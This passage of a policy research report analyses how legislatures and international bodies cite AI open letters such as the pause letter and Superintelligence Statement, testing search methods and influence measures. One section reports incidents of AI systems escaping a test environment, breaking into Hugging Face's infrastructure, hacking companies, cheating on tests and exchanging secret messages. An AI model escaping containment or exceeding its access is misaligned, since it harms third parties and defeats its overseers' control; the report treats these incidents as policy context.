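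The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the April update of the brief, also does not mention the statements. The service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that June, covers Britain, the European Union and China as well as the United States. It describes the licensing proposal Sam Altman made at the Senate hearing of May 2023 and the worry that licensing would shut out start-ups. It does not mention Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter and testified beside Altman.

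The 2025 report refers to the Future of Life Institute only as a publisher of legal reference material. One footnote credits the Institute with a timeline of when the European Union's AI Act takes effect, and two more link to the same website. These footnotes do not count as citations of a pause or superintelligence-ban statement.

Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, wrote all four documents. The absence of open letters from them is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because it may reflect one person's judgement of what was relevant over two years. It probably also reflects how the reports are organised, since they deal mainly with enacted laws, pending bills and the powers of federal agencies.

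The Sanders and Casar bill gives the Congressional Research Service a better reason to discuss a ban. But its catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Products* (2026), updated on 20 November, lists about 75 publications, and no title mentions a pause, a ban or superintelligence. Ten concern data centres and other infrastructure. Some of the publications could still cite a statement in their text. A legal note on antitrust law and cooperation on AI safety is worth checking early, because an agreement among rival labs to stop training might raise antitrust questions.

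### How UNESCO used the pause letter

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, responded on 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter's release. Its press release, which the magazine *Coordinates* (2023) reprinted that May, begins by citing calls by "over 1000 tech workers this week" for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In the same sentence, UNESCO urges countries to implement its own *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* immediately. It then says that this framework "provides all the necessary safeguards".

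UNESCO cited the pause letter without naming it, but the number of signatories, the week and the demand identify it. UNESCO wrongly included ChatGPT among the systems whose training the signatories wanted to pause, since the letter concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4. CGTN (2023), the Chinese state broadcaster, repeated the mistake and added Elon Musk's name. Musto (2023), in *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI*, reported the call for a pause without mentioning ChatGPT.

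UNESCO's member states had adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, sixteen months before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have affected its contents. It did affect the timing of UNESCO's announcement, because journalists worldwide were writing about a demand to stop AI development and UNESCO could offer them an agreed international text with a different remedy. This is symbolic use of the letter, and it is unusually easy to recognise because the remedy was adopted before the letter existed.

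UNESCO reported the demand for a pause without arguing against it or saying that it shared the signatories' aim. It still implied that a pause is unnecessary, since nobody would need one if the Recommendation already provided every necessary safeguard. A reader could reach that conclusion without seeing any argument about whether a pause would work.

The claim about safeguards is also doubtful. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said in a statement quoted by Fox News that the world needed "stronger ethical rules" and that it was "high time" for countries to put the framework into practice, which many evidently had not done. The Recommendation is not legally binding and does not limit how powerful a system a company may train. A government could carry it out in full without solving the problem the signatories feared, that developers could not understand or control what they were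 building.

Less than three weeks later, Paul Scully similarly described the British government's existing plans as aligned with the letter. He compared those plans with the letter's requests, whereas UNESCO mentioned the letter only as news before moving on to another subject.

UNESCO continued to promote its Recommendation. Its *AI Ethics* announced that eight technology companies had agreed to apply it at a forum in Kranj, Slovenia. In February 2024, Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's science minister, told UN News (2024) that UNESCO's recommendations had "really helped us to develop critical thinking about AI". She hoped to present a bill to Congress that March. Her remark suggests conceptual use, since it describes a change in how a government thought about regulation. However, she credited UNESCO's framework, and the pause letter should not share that credit just because UNESCO had once mentioned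 both in the same sentence.

### Other international documents

On 12 June 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the extinction statement without naming it. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and that the world had to take their warnings seriously. The comparison and the date, two weeks after the statement was published, make clear which text he meant.

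Guterres was launching a policy brief on false information and hatred online. He then said generative AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. Like UNESCO, he began with a warning about the most advanced AI and then made a proposal about something else, but he also endorsed the warning.

Guterres was vaguer when he addressed the Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first meeting on AI. He said the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks. Several had given such warnings in interviews and testimony as well as in the extinction statement, so his remark does not count as a citation of the statement. He also asked for a new UN body to help govern AI and for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control. Britain chaired the meeting. That spring, its government had sidestepped a peer's question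 about seeking a pause through the Council. The other speeches at the meeting still need checking.

In 2024, an advisory body appointed by Guterres published *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments, but not a pause. The General Assembly committed itself to the panel and the dialogue, as the Congressional Research Service noted in its 2025 report. The panel is mandated to produce summaries that are relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so it could hardly endorse a prohibition, though it could describe the Superintelligence Statement as part of the debate.

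The count does not yet include anything from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the panel, the dialogue or papers by the OECD. The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries, and 47 governments had adopted its AI principles by May 2025. It is too early to say which statement these bodies prefer.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024 that requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty does not mention the pause letter, and its moratorium clause covers uses of AI, not the training of more powerful systems. The clause is much closer to the Red Lines call, issued a year later, than to either statement that asks for a halt.

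## Counting the citations and finding the ones that searches miss

Official documents from March 2023 to March 2026 cite the four statements at least 23 times. Fifteen of these citations are of the pause letter and two are of the Superintelligence Statement, so 17 are of a statement that asks for a halt. Another four are of the extinction statement and two are of the Red Lines call. Nobody else appears to have published a count of official citations for any of the four statements.

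The figure is a minimum because it includes only citations that someone has found and that meet the counting rule. Many hearings, debates and reports remain unchecked.

### The citations located so far

| Record | Year | Statement | Named | Unnamed | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearings | 2023 | Pause letter | 0 | 3 | All reject |
| Findings of a US Senate bill | 2026 | Pause letter | 1 | 0 | Endorses |
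| Findings of the same bill | 2026 | Superintelligence Statement | 0 | 1 | Endorses |
| Speeches in the Austrian National Council and the Lords | 2023 | Pause letter | 1 | 1 | Both report |
| Speeches in the Lords | 2026 | Pause letter | 0 | 1 | Reports |
| Speeches in the Lords | 2026 | Superintelligence Statement | 0 | 1 | Endorses |
| Speeches in the Lords | 2026 | Extinction statement | 0 | 3 | All endorse |
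| Speeches in the Lords | 2026 | Red Lines call | 2 | 0 | Both endorse |
| Written questions and answers, Britain and Germany | 2023 | Pause letter | 4 | 2 | All report |
| House of Lords Library briefing | 2023 | Pause letter | 1 | 0 | Reports |
| UNESCO press release | 2023 | Pause letter | 0 | 1 | Reports |
| Remarks by the UN Secretary-General | 2023 | Extinction statement | 0 | 1 | Endorses |

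The "Reports" category covers every citation whose author did not clearly support or oppose the statement's demand, including Lord Goldsmith's reference to the pause letter. The German opposition's question counts as unnamed because it described the letter and linked to it without naming it.

The two citations in a bill's findings are both in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026. One finding gives the pause letter's title and the early figure of more than 1,000 signatories. It quotes the letter's demand in full, including the requirement that a pause be verifiable and the fallback of a government moratorium. The next finding quotes the Superintelligence Statement's demand, including both conditions, and attributes it to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders", but does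 not give the statement's title. Neither finding mentions the Future of Life Institute.

Both citations count as endorsements because the findings describe the signatories as calling for "reasonable pauses". But the bill itself would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. A lab could keep training larger models in the data centres it already had. Only Sanders has backed the findings so far, since the Senate has not voted on them. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the measure with him, so a House version with the same findings would add two more citations.

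The table has no citations from 2024 or 2025. This gap may only reflect which records people have read, rather than whether politicians cited the pause letter in those years. The MPs' debate on AI safety in December 2025, for example, still needs checking.

Of the 17 citations of a statement that asks for a halt, ten include neither the statement's title nor the Institute's name, so a search for either would find at most seven, or 41 percent. The true share is probably lower, because citations that include a name are easier to find and are likely to be over-represented in any list.

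### Testing searches on two Lords debates

A search's recall is the share of all real citations that it finds, and its precision is the share of its results that are real citations. Returning every speech in Hansard would give perfect recall but almost no precision, while returning a single correct speech would give perfect precision but might miss all the other citations.

The Lords debates of 8 and 29 January 2026 are short enough to check by reading. The transcripts on Parallel Parliament contain 24 speeches, counting interruptions as part of a peer's main speech and leaving out a whip's reminder about time. Two of the speeches cite a statement calling for a halt. Goldsmith cited the pause letter on 8 January, and Baroness Foster cited the Superintelligence Statement on 29 January.

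In the test below, each speech that contains the search term counts as one result. A result is correct only if the matching words are part of a citation of one of those two statements. The search also matches other forms of a word, so "prohibit" finds "prohibition".

| Search term | Speeches found | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of either statement | 0 | 0 | – | 0 of 2 |
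| "Future of Life Institute" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 of 2 |
| "pause" | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| "Hinton" | 5 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| "Musk" | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| "800" | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| "prohibit" | 4 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| "moratorium" | 10 | 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| "moratorium" or "prohibit" | 11 | 2 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 2 |
| "letter" or "statement" | 3 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

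A search for the titles returns no results, so it misses both citations and its precision cannot be calculated. A search for "open letter" also returns nothing. A search for "pause" misses both citations too, because Goldsmith had described the letter's demand as a moratorium. It returns only Lord Hunt's remark about what Demis Hassabis had said at Davos.

Searching for signatories' names gives mixed results. A search for "Musk" finds Goldsmith's citation, but also a speech in which Lord Strasburger mentioned Musk's warnings without referring to a letter. Five speeches name Hinton, who signed the Superintelligence Statement, but none names him when referring to it. Foster, who cited the statement, mentioned Hinton in both debates, but only to report Hinton's remarks about AI. Goldsmith named Hinton as a signatory of the extinction statement.

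A search for 800 finds only Foster's speech, because she gave that as the number of prominent signatories and no other speaker used the figure. But the searcher has to know which number to try. Searches for the exact totals on the Institute's main website find nothing.

Signatory counts will also become less reliable for identifying which letter a document cites. In 2023, UNESCO identified the pause letter by its "over 1000 tech workers" and their demand. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed another letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A speaker who used UNESCO's description now could mean either letter.

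Searching for the demand finds both citations but also returns nine other speeches. Most are by peers who discussed a moratorium because it was the subject of the debate. Outside the two debates, the House of Lords Library's briefing for 8 January would be another false match, because it describes ControlAI's proposed ban but cites neither statement.

Searching for "letter" and "statement" works best, and the only false match is Baroness Ritchie's reference to the extinction statement. But that search was easy to devise after reading the transcripts, and it works only because both debates were already known to be about AI. Across all of Hansard, it would return thousands of letters from constituents and statements by ministers. It would also have found only one of the three Senate citations from 2023. Senator Rounds mentioned "a letter", but Shyam Sankar referred only to the length of the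 pause, and Senator Blumenthal said that experts had "written".

Title searches can also distort comparisons between statements. Peers cited the four statements seven times in total in these debates. A search for "AI Red Lines" finds both citations of the Red Lines call, but searches for the other three titles find nothing. Anyone relying on titles would conclude that peers had cited only the Red Lines call, when they had cited the extinction statement more often. This kind of count gives an advantage to campaigns with short, distinctive names, regardless of their support.

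Precision and recall also depend on decisions about borderline cases. In the Parallel Parliament transcript for 29 January, Lord Clement-Jones attributes the Superintelligence Statement's demand to the Red Lines call. His speech counts as a false match in the search for "prohibit". If it counted as a second citation of the Superintelligence Statement, the search's precision would double to two in four and its recall would be two in three.

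Even transcripts can contain errors when they come from an intermediary. In Westminster Brief's archive, the page *Lord Fairfax of Cameron* (2026) lists two contributions by Fairfax on 8 January. The second opens by thanking "my noble friend Lord Fairfax" and is Lord Colgrain's speech. The page also files the session under oral questions, although it was a debate in Grand Committee. Colgrain cited no statement, so the misattribution does no harm here, but the same mistake with Goldsmith's speech would have credited two citations to the wrong peer.

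### A survey of attitudes in Congress

A survey published online in January 2026 used AI models to summarise the views of every member of the US Congress on AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, searched the web for each member's public statements on the subject. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China.

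The survey classed roughly 20 members of Congress as taking AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them out of the charts. Belief in AGI did not follow party lines, though the members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats.

These scores measure attitudes, so a member can score highly without ever mentioning an open letter. The evidence can come from interviews or podcasts, which are not official documents. The summary's only evidence for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is a 2023 podcast. A high score also doesn't imply support for a halt. Rounds and Blumenthal are among the 20, and both dismissed a pause when they cited the pause letter.

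Sanders is also on the list, so it includes every member of Congress known to have cited either statement calling for a halt. Three members are too few to prove a connection, but the list would be a sensible guide to whose speeches to read first. The 151 are a weaker guide because a web search can easily miss a remark halfway through a long hearing, so a lack of quotations does not show that a member said nothing.

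The author acknowledged that the survey's summaries of people's beliefs are subjective, that politicians change their minds, and that an AI model's scores are noisy. The author also disclosed relying heavily on AI to write the code, and checking many of the quotations but only some of the scores. Invented quotations were rare, though Claude had made at least one small error.

The same method could count citations if the model had to return the exact passage and the official record it came from. A person would still need to read each passage, for the reasons Clement-Jones's speech illustrates.

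### What Overton can and cannot find

Overton, a commercial index of policy documents launched in 2019, looks like a quicker way to count citations. It covers publications by governments, intergovernmental organisations and think tanks, and links each document to the research and policy papers it cites. Overton reports having more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources, with about 10 million citations between policy documents.

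Overton's coverage suits this task better than its matching does. It always tries to collect testimony and government documents, and its collection criteria list parliamentary transcripts as a source. It does not make a special effort to track primary legislation, though according to its blog the index includes draft bills. It normally leaves out news and announcements, so it could well miss a press release like UNESCO's.

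Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains how its software finds references in the documents it has collected. The software splits the text into chunks, usually paragraphs, and scores each one for signs of a reference, such as italics, authors' names, journal titles or "et al." If the score is high enough, the software picks out details such as the title, source and year, then looks for a matching work in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, or in Overton's own database. It accepts a match only if the result is similar enough to the original paragraph.

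Raising the thresholds improves precision but lowers recall, and Overton would rather miss a reference than get one wrong. For scholarly works, it aims for at least 98 percent precision and at least 80 percent recall. In practice, recall is above 95 percent for most English-language sources that cite journal articles.

Those figures do not apply to open letters. The pause letter is a page on a campaign group's website, so unless it is in Crossref, Overton can link a citation to it only if it has collected the letter itself as a policy document. Even then, Overton can hold a transcript and miss the citation in it. Goldsmith's mention of two signatories gives the software no title, publisher or year to match, and Foster's description gives it even less to work with.

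A full-text search avoids part of the problem. *Following research into the halls of power*, the United Nations University's account of its trial of Overton, distinguishes documents that formally cite a paper from those that only mention an institute by name. A full-text search for the pause letter's title would find Sanders's data centre bill and the two British written questions of March 2023, provided Overton has indexed them. It would still miss Goldsmith and Foster, for the same reason that a title search of Hansard does.

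Searches for abbreviations can instead return false matches, as UNU found with short acronyms. In 2023 the British minister Paul Scully called the pause letter "FLI's letter", but a search for "FLI" would also match any other organisation or term that shares those letters.

UNU learned to distrust large results after one mistaken query returned the entire database, about 27 million documents. Its trial account listed at most about 150 documents per query, but UNU stresses that the totals were always exact. They are exact only for documents that matched the query, so they exclude any citations the query missed.

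There appears to be no published Overton figure for either formal citations of the pause letter or mentions of it in the text. Any future figure should include the search terms and date, because the database keeps growing.

### Why a rise in citations needs a denominator

Suppose politicians cite the pause letter in three of 30 parliamentary debates on AI one year and in six of 120 the next. The number of debates with a citation doubles, but their share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent because the total number of debates quadruples. Without that total, the doubling would suggest that the campaign was gaining influence.

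In the debate of 8 January, four of 13 speakers cited at least one of the four statements. On 29 January, two of 11 did, a smaller share. If only the pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement count, the share rose slightly, from one in 13 to one in 11. Neither change means much with so few speakers.

Those two debates are in the table because they contain citations, so they are also a poor sample of what the Lords said about AI that year. Peers discussed AI legislation on 4 June and 16 July without citing any of the statements. Westminster Brief also lists an exchange on Britain's preparedness for AI on 22 January, and Parallel Parliament lists one on superintelligent AI on 26 January. Baroness Berger asked a question about superintelligence on 3 February.

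This makes seven sessions, of which two are known to contain a citation and two to contain none. The other three still need a full check of every speaker, so the share of sessions with a citation could be anywhere from 29 to 71 percent. The Lords also held other debates on AI in 2026, so even a complete check of these seven would not give a rate for the year.

The share of documents in a database that contain citations can change as the database adds documents, even if policymakers cite as often as before. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed 17.5 million documents from Overton's June 2025 database. They found references to scholarly work in 7.7 percent of documents, and the share was lower among more recent ones. One possible reason is that Overton has added more government documents over time, and only 4.7 percent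 of those contain a detected scholarly reference.

References to other policy documents were more common in recent publications, but this too may partly reflect the database. Overton finds such references by matching them to documents it already holds, so it finds more as its collection grows. If citations of the pause letter rose in Overton between 2024 and 2026, part of the rise could have the same cause. Comparing a fixed set of sources over the whole period would reduce the problem.

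Only 7.4 percent of government documents in the Overton database contain a detected reference to another policy document. Most official documents that don't cite the pause letter therefore cite almost nothing else that Overton detects, so a missing citation is not evidence that officials had rejected the letter.

For bills, the denominator could be all AI bills or only those that would restrict AI development. The second is more informative, because legislators writing a bill on school software have little reason to mention a pause. Even so, citations may fall as proposals move closer to the statements. Sanders's March bill cites both statements to support halting data centre construction. In September, Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence outright, and their published summary cites neither. Unless the full text adds a citation, the count would fall from two to zero even though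 Sanders had moved closer to what the Superintelligence Statement demands.

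## Testing whether a citation shows influence

Citations can fall while a politician's demands grow, as happened with Senator Bernie Sanders's two bills. Researchers who study how governments use scientific papers have met a similar problem. They can infer from a citation that an official had the paper and found it relevant, but they can seldom tell whether it changed what the official did.

### What officials use citations for

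Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, worked backwards from 86 documents on childhood obesity that government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015. Only 40 cited any obesity research, and 27 cited peer-reviewed research. Most citations supported an argument or a policy choice.

A few documents included an explanation of what the research had contributed. For example, the planners of one programme for overweight children said they had adapted it from an existing evidence-based programme. More often, Newson and colleagues could not tell whether a paper had shaped a decision or only made it look better supported. Two papers on the dangers of childhood obesity were each cited in eight documents, and the researchers could not see why officials had preferred them to similar papers. They suspected officials had sometimes repeated citations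 from earlier documents.

The study also found research that officials used but did not cite. They described the results of clinical trials without naming the trials, or cited a review but none of the studies in it. More than a quarter of the documents were not public, so an outside search would have missed them. The study covers one policy in one Australian state, and one researcher did all the coding, but it shows that citations can both overstate and understate the use of research in the same set of documents.

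A broader sample gives a rough idea of the proportions. Yu, Murat and colleagues (2023), in *How can policy document mentions to scholarly papers be interpreted?*, drew 885 records from Altmetric, a database that tracks mentions of research outside academic journals. They had to discard 29 percent, including 7 percent where they could not find the paper in the document that supposedly mentioned it. They sorted the rest by purpose:

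| Purpose of the citation | Share |
|---|---|
| To support an argument | 41.2% |
| To give the source of a fact, concept or method | 21.0% |
| To point readers to background or further reading | 18.3% |
| To build new reasoning on the paper or analyse its contents | 7.5% |
| Unclear | 11.6% |

The researchers took up to five records from each source of policy documents, so a small institute counts as much as a large international agency. The shares are therefore not estimates for policy documents as a whole. Yu and colleagues conclude that such mentions can reflect a paper's impact on policymaking. Their evidence does not support that conclusion, because a reader of a finished document can see that a paper supports an argument, but not whether the author held that view before finding the paper.

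Evidence from Congress suggests that people often hold a view before they find a paper to cite for it. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications by ideological think tanks. Only 5 to 6 percent of the scientific papers cited were cited by both political sides, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party made no difference. The gap remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. In documents about the minimum wage, two think tanks with opposing politics cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common.

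When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents cited an average of 196 more scientific papers in the next two-year Congress, although its subject had not changed. Most of its meeting documents are hearing transcripts and witnesses' statements, so whoever invites the witnesses also helps decide what gets cited. The choice of witnesses also shaped the Senate hearing of April 2023, where all three rejected a pause.

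Citations from both parties are not necessarily better evidence of influence than citations from one. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that other policy documents cite a think tank's work about 37 percent more often when that work draws on papers that both sides cite. They stress that this is a correlation and that the two sides may use the same paper for different purposes. The pause letter would qualify as a bipartisan source because Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, both cited it, but both did so to reject a pause.

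### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

None of these studies could compare officials who saw a piece of research with similar officials who did not. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, made this comparison among 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention in Brasília. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later to find out which towns were sending reminders.

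A mayor's attendance at the session made the town 10 percentage points more likely to send reminders. In the control group, where mayors were not invited, 32 percent of towns sent them. Research can therefore change policy, but its influence is easy to overstate. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest, about 42 percent of their towns sent reminders, and roughly three in four of those towns would have done so anyway. An observer without a control group could have attributed all of those towns' reminders to the session.

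Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, unlike a pause in AI development. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, about a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs after seeing a study's results.

Nobody can repeat this design with the pause letter, because every legislator could read it the day it appeared. Researchers have to rely on argument to judge what would have happened without the statements.

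### Boswell and Dür on detecting influence

Christina Boswell's *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008) divides the symbolic use of expertise into two kinds. Legitimising use is meant to make an organisation look competent, as when UNESCO mentioned the pause letter to promote its own ethics framework. Substantiating use is meant to back a particular position in a dispute, as when Baroness Foster cited the Superintelligence Statement in support of a prohibition.

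Boswell's main example is the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research for better policy. Several of its studies came too late to inform policy. One, on reception systems for asylum seekers, appeared in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force. Few officials outside the network's staff knew the network's work. Boswell concludes that the network mainly gave the Commission legitimacy, and that senior officials later saw it as a way to win support for disputed policies. Boswell chose the department because it was likely to use research symbolically, so the case shows that symbolic use happens but not how often.

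The example suggests checking whether the research arrived before the decision and whether the official describes it accurately. Research that arrives after a decision cannot have shaped it, and people who rely on a source to make a decision usually read it closely. Rounds left out the pause letter's six-month term and asked about the United States slowing down alone. A senator using the letter to design a policy would be unlikely to make those errors.

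Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three ways to find out whether a campaign or lobby group influenced a decision:

- **Process tracing** follows the steps from a group's request to the final decision. It tends to underestimate influence, because private meetings leave gaps in the record and researchers may take missing evidence as proof that nothing happened.
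- **Reputation**, which Dür calls attributed influence, relies on asking participants and observers who was influential. It measures perceptions. Groups may exaggerate their success to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents.
- **Preference attainment** compares the outcome with what the group wanted. It can pick up secret lobbying, but tends to overestimate influence because other causes may have produced the same outcome.

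The third method can mislead, as with the European Union's AI Act. Work on general-purpose AI had begun before the pause letter existed, but in a simple comparison the Act's article on foundation models would still count as a success for the letter.

Dür recommends combining methods so that their errors partly offset each other. For the statements, the methods to combine are process tracing and preference attainment, since nobody appears to have surveyed legislators about the statements' influence.

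### Five tests and five cases

Five questions put these ideas into a form that fits hearings, speeches and bills:

1. **Did the statement or citation come before the decision?** If not, it cannot have caused it.
2. **Did the speaker's position change?** A speaker who already held the view may only have borrowed a quotation.
3. **Does the operative text follow the statement?** Distinctive wording or details are better evidence than a shared general aim.
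4. **Did the government respond?** A reply on the substance shows that the demand reached people who could act on it, even if they refused.
5. **Would the act probably have happened anyway?** This guards against the error that a control group would expose.

| Case | Came before a decision? | Position changed? | Text follows the statement? | Government responded? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
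| Rounds's questions, April 2023 | No decision followed | No | No text | No | The hearing, yes; the questions, probably not |
| Foster's speech, January 2026 | No decision followed | Not shown | No text | Not to this demand | Yes, in some form |
| California's AJR 6, May 2023 | Yes | Not shown | Yes, mostly word for word | No | Not in this form |
| Sanders and Casar's ban bill, September 2026 | Yes | Sanders's proposals became stricter | In its general aim only | Not to the bill directly | Probably |
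| Sobel's ban bill, September 2026 | Yes | Not shown | In its general aim only | Yes, it refused support | Probably |

Rounds would have had little reason to ask three witnesses about a pause if the pause letter had not been in the news. The letter therefore affected what the subcommittee discussed. But Dür defines influence as the ability to move a decision towards one's own preferences, and this exchange moved no decision towards a pause. Rounds announced his opposition to a pause before he asked for the witnesses' views. The letter had no visible influence on policy, except perhaps to help opponents of a pause.

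Foster's speech is harder to judge because she supported the demand. She had already referred to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in a debate three weeks earlier, so the speech was not a sudden change of view. Evidence that the Superintelligence Statement changed her mind would have to come from before October 2025, ideally a speech or article in which she took a different view. The debate was already about a moratorium, so she would probably have made a similar speech without the statement.

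The statement gave Foster a large number of signatories to cite. Boswell distinguishes disputes that people expect evidence to settle from those they expect popular support to settle. An open letter can serve in both, which few scientific papers can do, and Foster used the statement in both ways by citing its prominent signatories alongside its many ordinary ones. This was a substantiating use, and there is no sign that it affected the government.

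AJR 6, the California resolution that copied the pause letter, is the clearest evidence of influence among the five. Bill Essayli could not have matched the letter's wording so closely by chance. This is instrumental use in the narrow sense that the source determined what the drafter wrote. The influence went no further because the Assembly never voted on the resolution. Yet AJR 6 adds nothing to the citation count, while Rounds's hostile questions add one.

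### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Both ban bills appeared shortly after an event that could have prompted them even without an open letter. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) describes the event, relying on press reports and the companies' own accounts. During an internal test, an OpenAI system used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the environment meant to contain it. It then broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to complete its assigned task.

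The system was active outside its test environment for about four days and took thousands of actions on the open internet. It also affected a customer account at Modal Labs, another technology company. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for a week. Newspapers were covering the story by 21 July.

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, sent its letter on 31 July with dozens of other organisations and several academics. They asked Congress to investigate and to consider binding safeguards and independent oversight, but did not ask for a pause. The Future of Life Institute also signed the letter, which was based on a recent incident and mentioned neither of the institute's own statements.

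On 3 September, the five lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The legislators pointed to reports of AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called on the leading labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with terms that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify.

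The legislators described coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They did not want pacing to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They cited neither the pause letter nor the Superintelligence Statement.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on the same day, and Alex Sobel introduced his in the House of Commons five days later. All three initiatives came in early September, within seven weeks of the first press reports about Hugging Face but more than ten months after the Superintelligence Statement came out the previous October. The statement therefore does not explain their timing.

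The summer break may explain some of the timing, since Congress and Parliament normally do little legislative business in August. But the state legislators had no such constraint, and they gave the agents' behaviour as their reason.

The incident explains much less well what each group asked for. After the same summer of news, Public Citizen asked for an investigation, the state legislators for coordinated pacing, and Sanders and Sobel for a ban. They seem to have used the incident to argue for remedies they already favoured or were ready to consider. The statements could have helped form those preferences, so the incident does not rule out their influence, but it makes that influence much harder to isolate in anything that happened after July 2026.

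### Verdicts on the two ban bills

Sanders's data centre bill is useful evidence because it came before the Hugging Face incident. He cited both statements as reasons for a halt in March 2026, four months before the story broke, so he already knew what they demanded. This is better evidence that they influenced him than anything in the published material for the September bill, though he may have chosen the data centre moratorium first and looked for support afterwards.

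Between March and September, Bernie Sanders's proposal grew from a halt in construction to a permanent ban on superintelligence. The statements are a poor explanation for that change, because he or his staff had already read them when he made the narrower proposal. The behaviour of AI agents explains it better. In its September release, his office said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. It also described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had reached the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages before the company found out.

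The statements probably contributed to Sanders's case for a halt, and the incidents probably account for much of the escalation. Any drafts of the September bill written before July would weaken the conclusion about the incidents. There is no comparable evidence about Casar.

The order of events suggests another cause for Sobel's bill. He had endorsed an international prohibition by December 2025, seven months before the incident, and had apparently signed the Superintelligence Statement. ControlAI then wrote the draft that matches his bill. Process tracing seldom produces such a direct link between a campaign group and a legislative proposal, but this link is to ControlAI rather than the organisation behind the Superintelligence Statement.

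Signing the statement may have been one of Sobel's steps towards sponsoring a bill. Since ControlAI already had many supporters in Parliament, it could probably have found a sponsor without the statement. The bill is good evidence that ControlAI influenced a backbencher, but weak evidence of the statement's influence.

MLex noted before the bill's introduction that private members' bills usually have little chance of becoming law without government support, and that their sponsors often use them to raise awareness. Sobel's bill did make ministers take a position. The narrower security measures they were considering could be a concession to the campaign, a response to the summer's incidents or work already under way, and the public record does not show which.

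### The case that citations understate influence

Legislators can use a source without citing it, as AJR 6 shows. A citation count will miss such use, even when the source has shaped the whole text.

Influence can also come long before a law. Dür points out that a group may succeed when officials decide which problems to address, and the group then has no need to lobby over the details. In June 2025, members of a House committee discussed superintelligence at length without citing a letter. If the pause letter and the extinction statement had helped make such questions respectable, members would have had less reason to cite them by then, and citations could fall because the idea had succeeded.

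The state legislators' joint statement is a plausible example of influence because its argument resembles the pause letter's. The legislators addressed AI labs first, as the letter had. They wanted an agreement that outsiders could verify, and they wanted safety work to get ahead of the race to build more capable systems.

Uncredited influence is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If a citation is treated as proof of influence and a missing citation as proof that the idea has become common knowledge, no evidence could count against the claim that the campaign had influence. The ideas are also older than the statements. Sam Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence well before the pause letter, and verification is a standard part of arms control. Legislators and letter-writers who sound alike may have drawn on the same earlier sources.

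A claim of uncredited influence therefore needs a specific trace, such as copied wording, an early draft or a legislator's account. AJR 6 clearly meets this standard, but the joint statement does not, especially since more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked Washington that July for a way to slow AI, an appeal much closer to the legislators' own. Requiring a trace will miss some real influence, as Dür warns about process tracing, but it prevents campaigners from claiming credit for every politician's concern about AI.

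### The case that citations overstate influence

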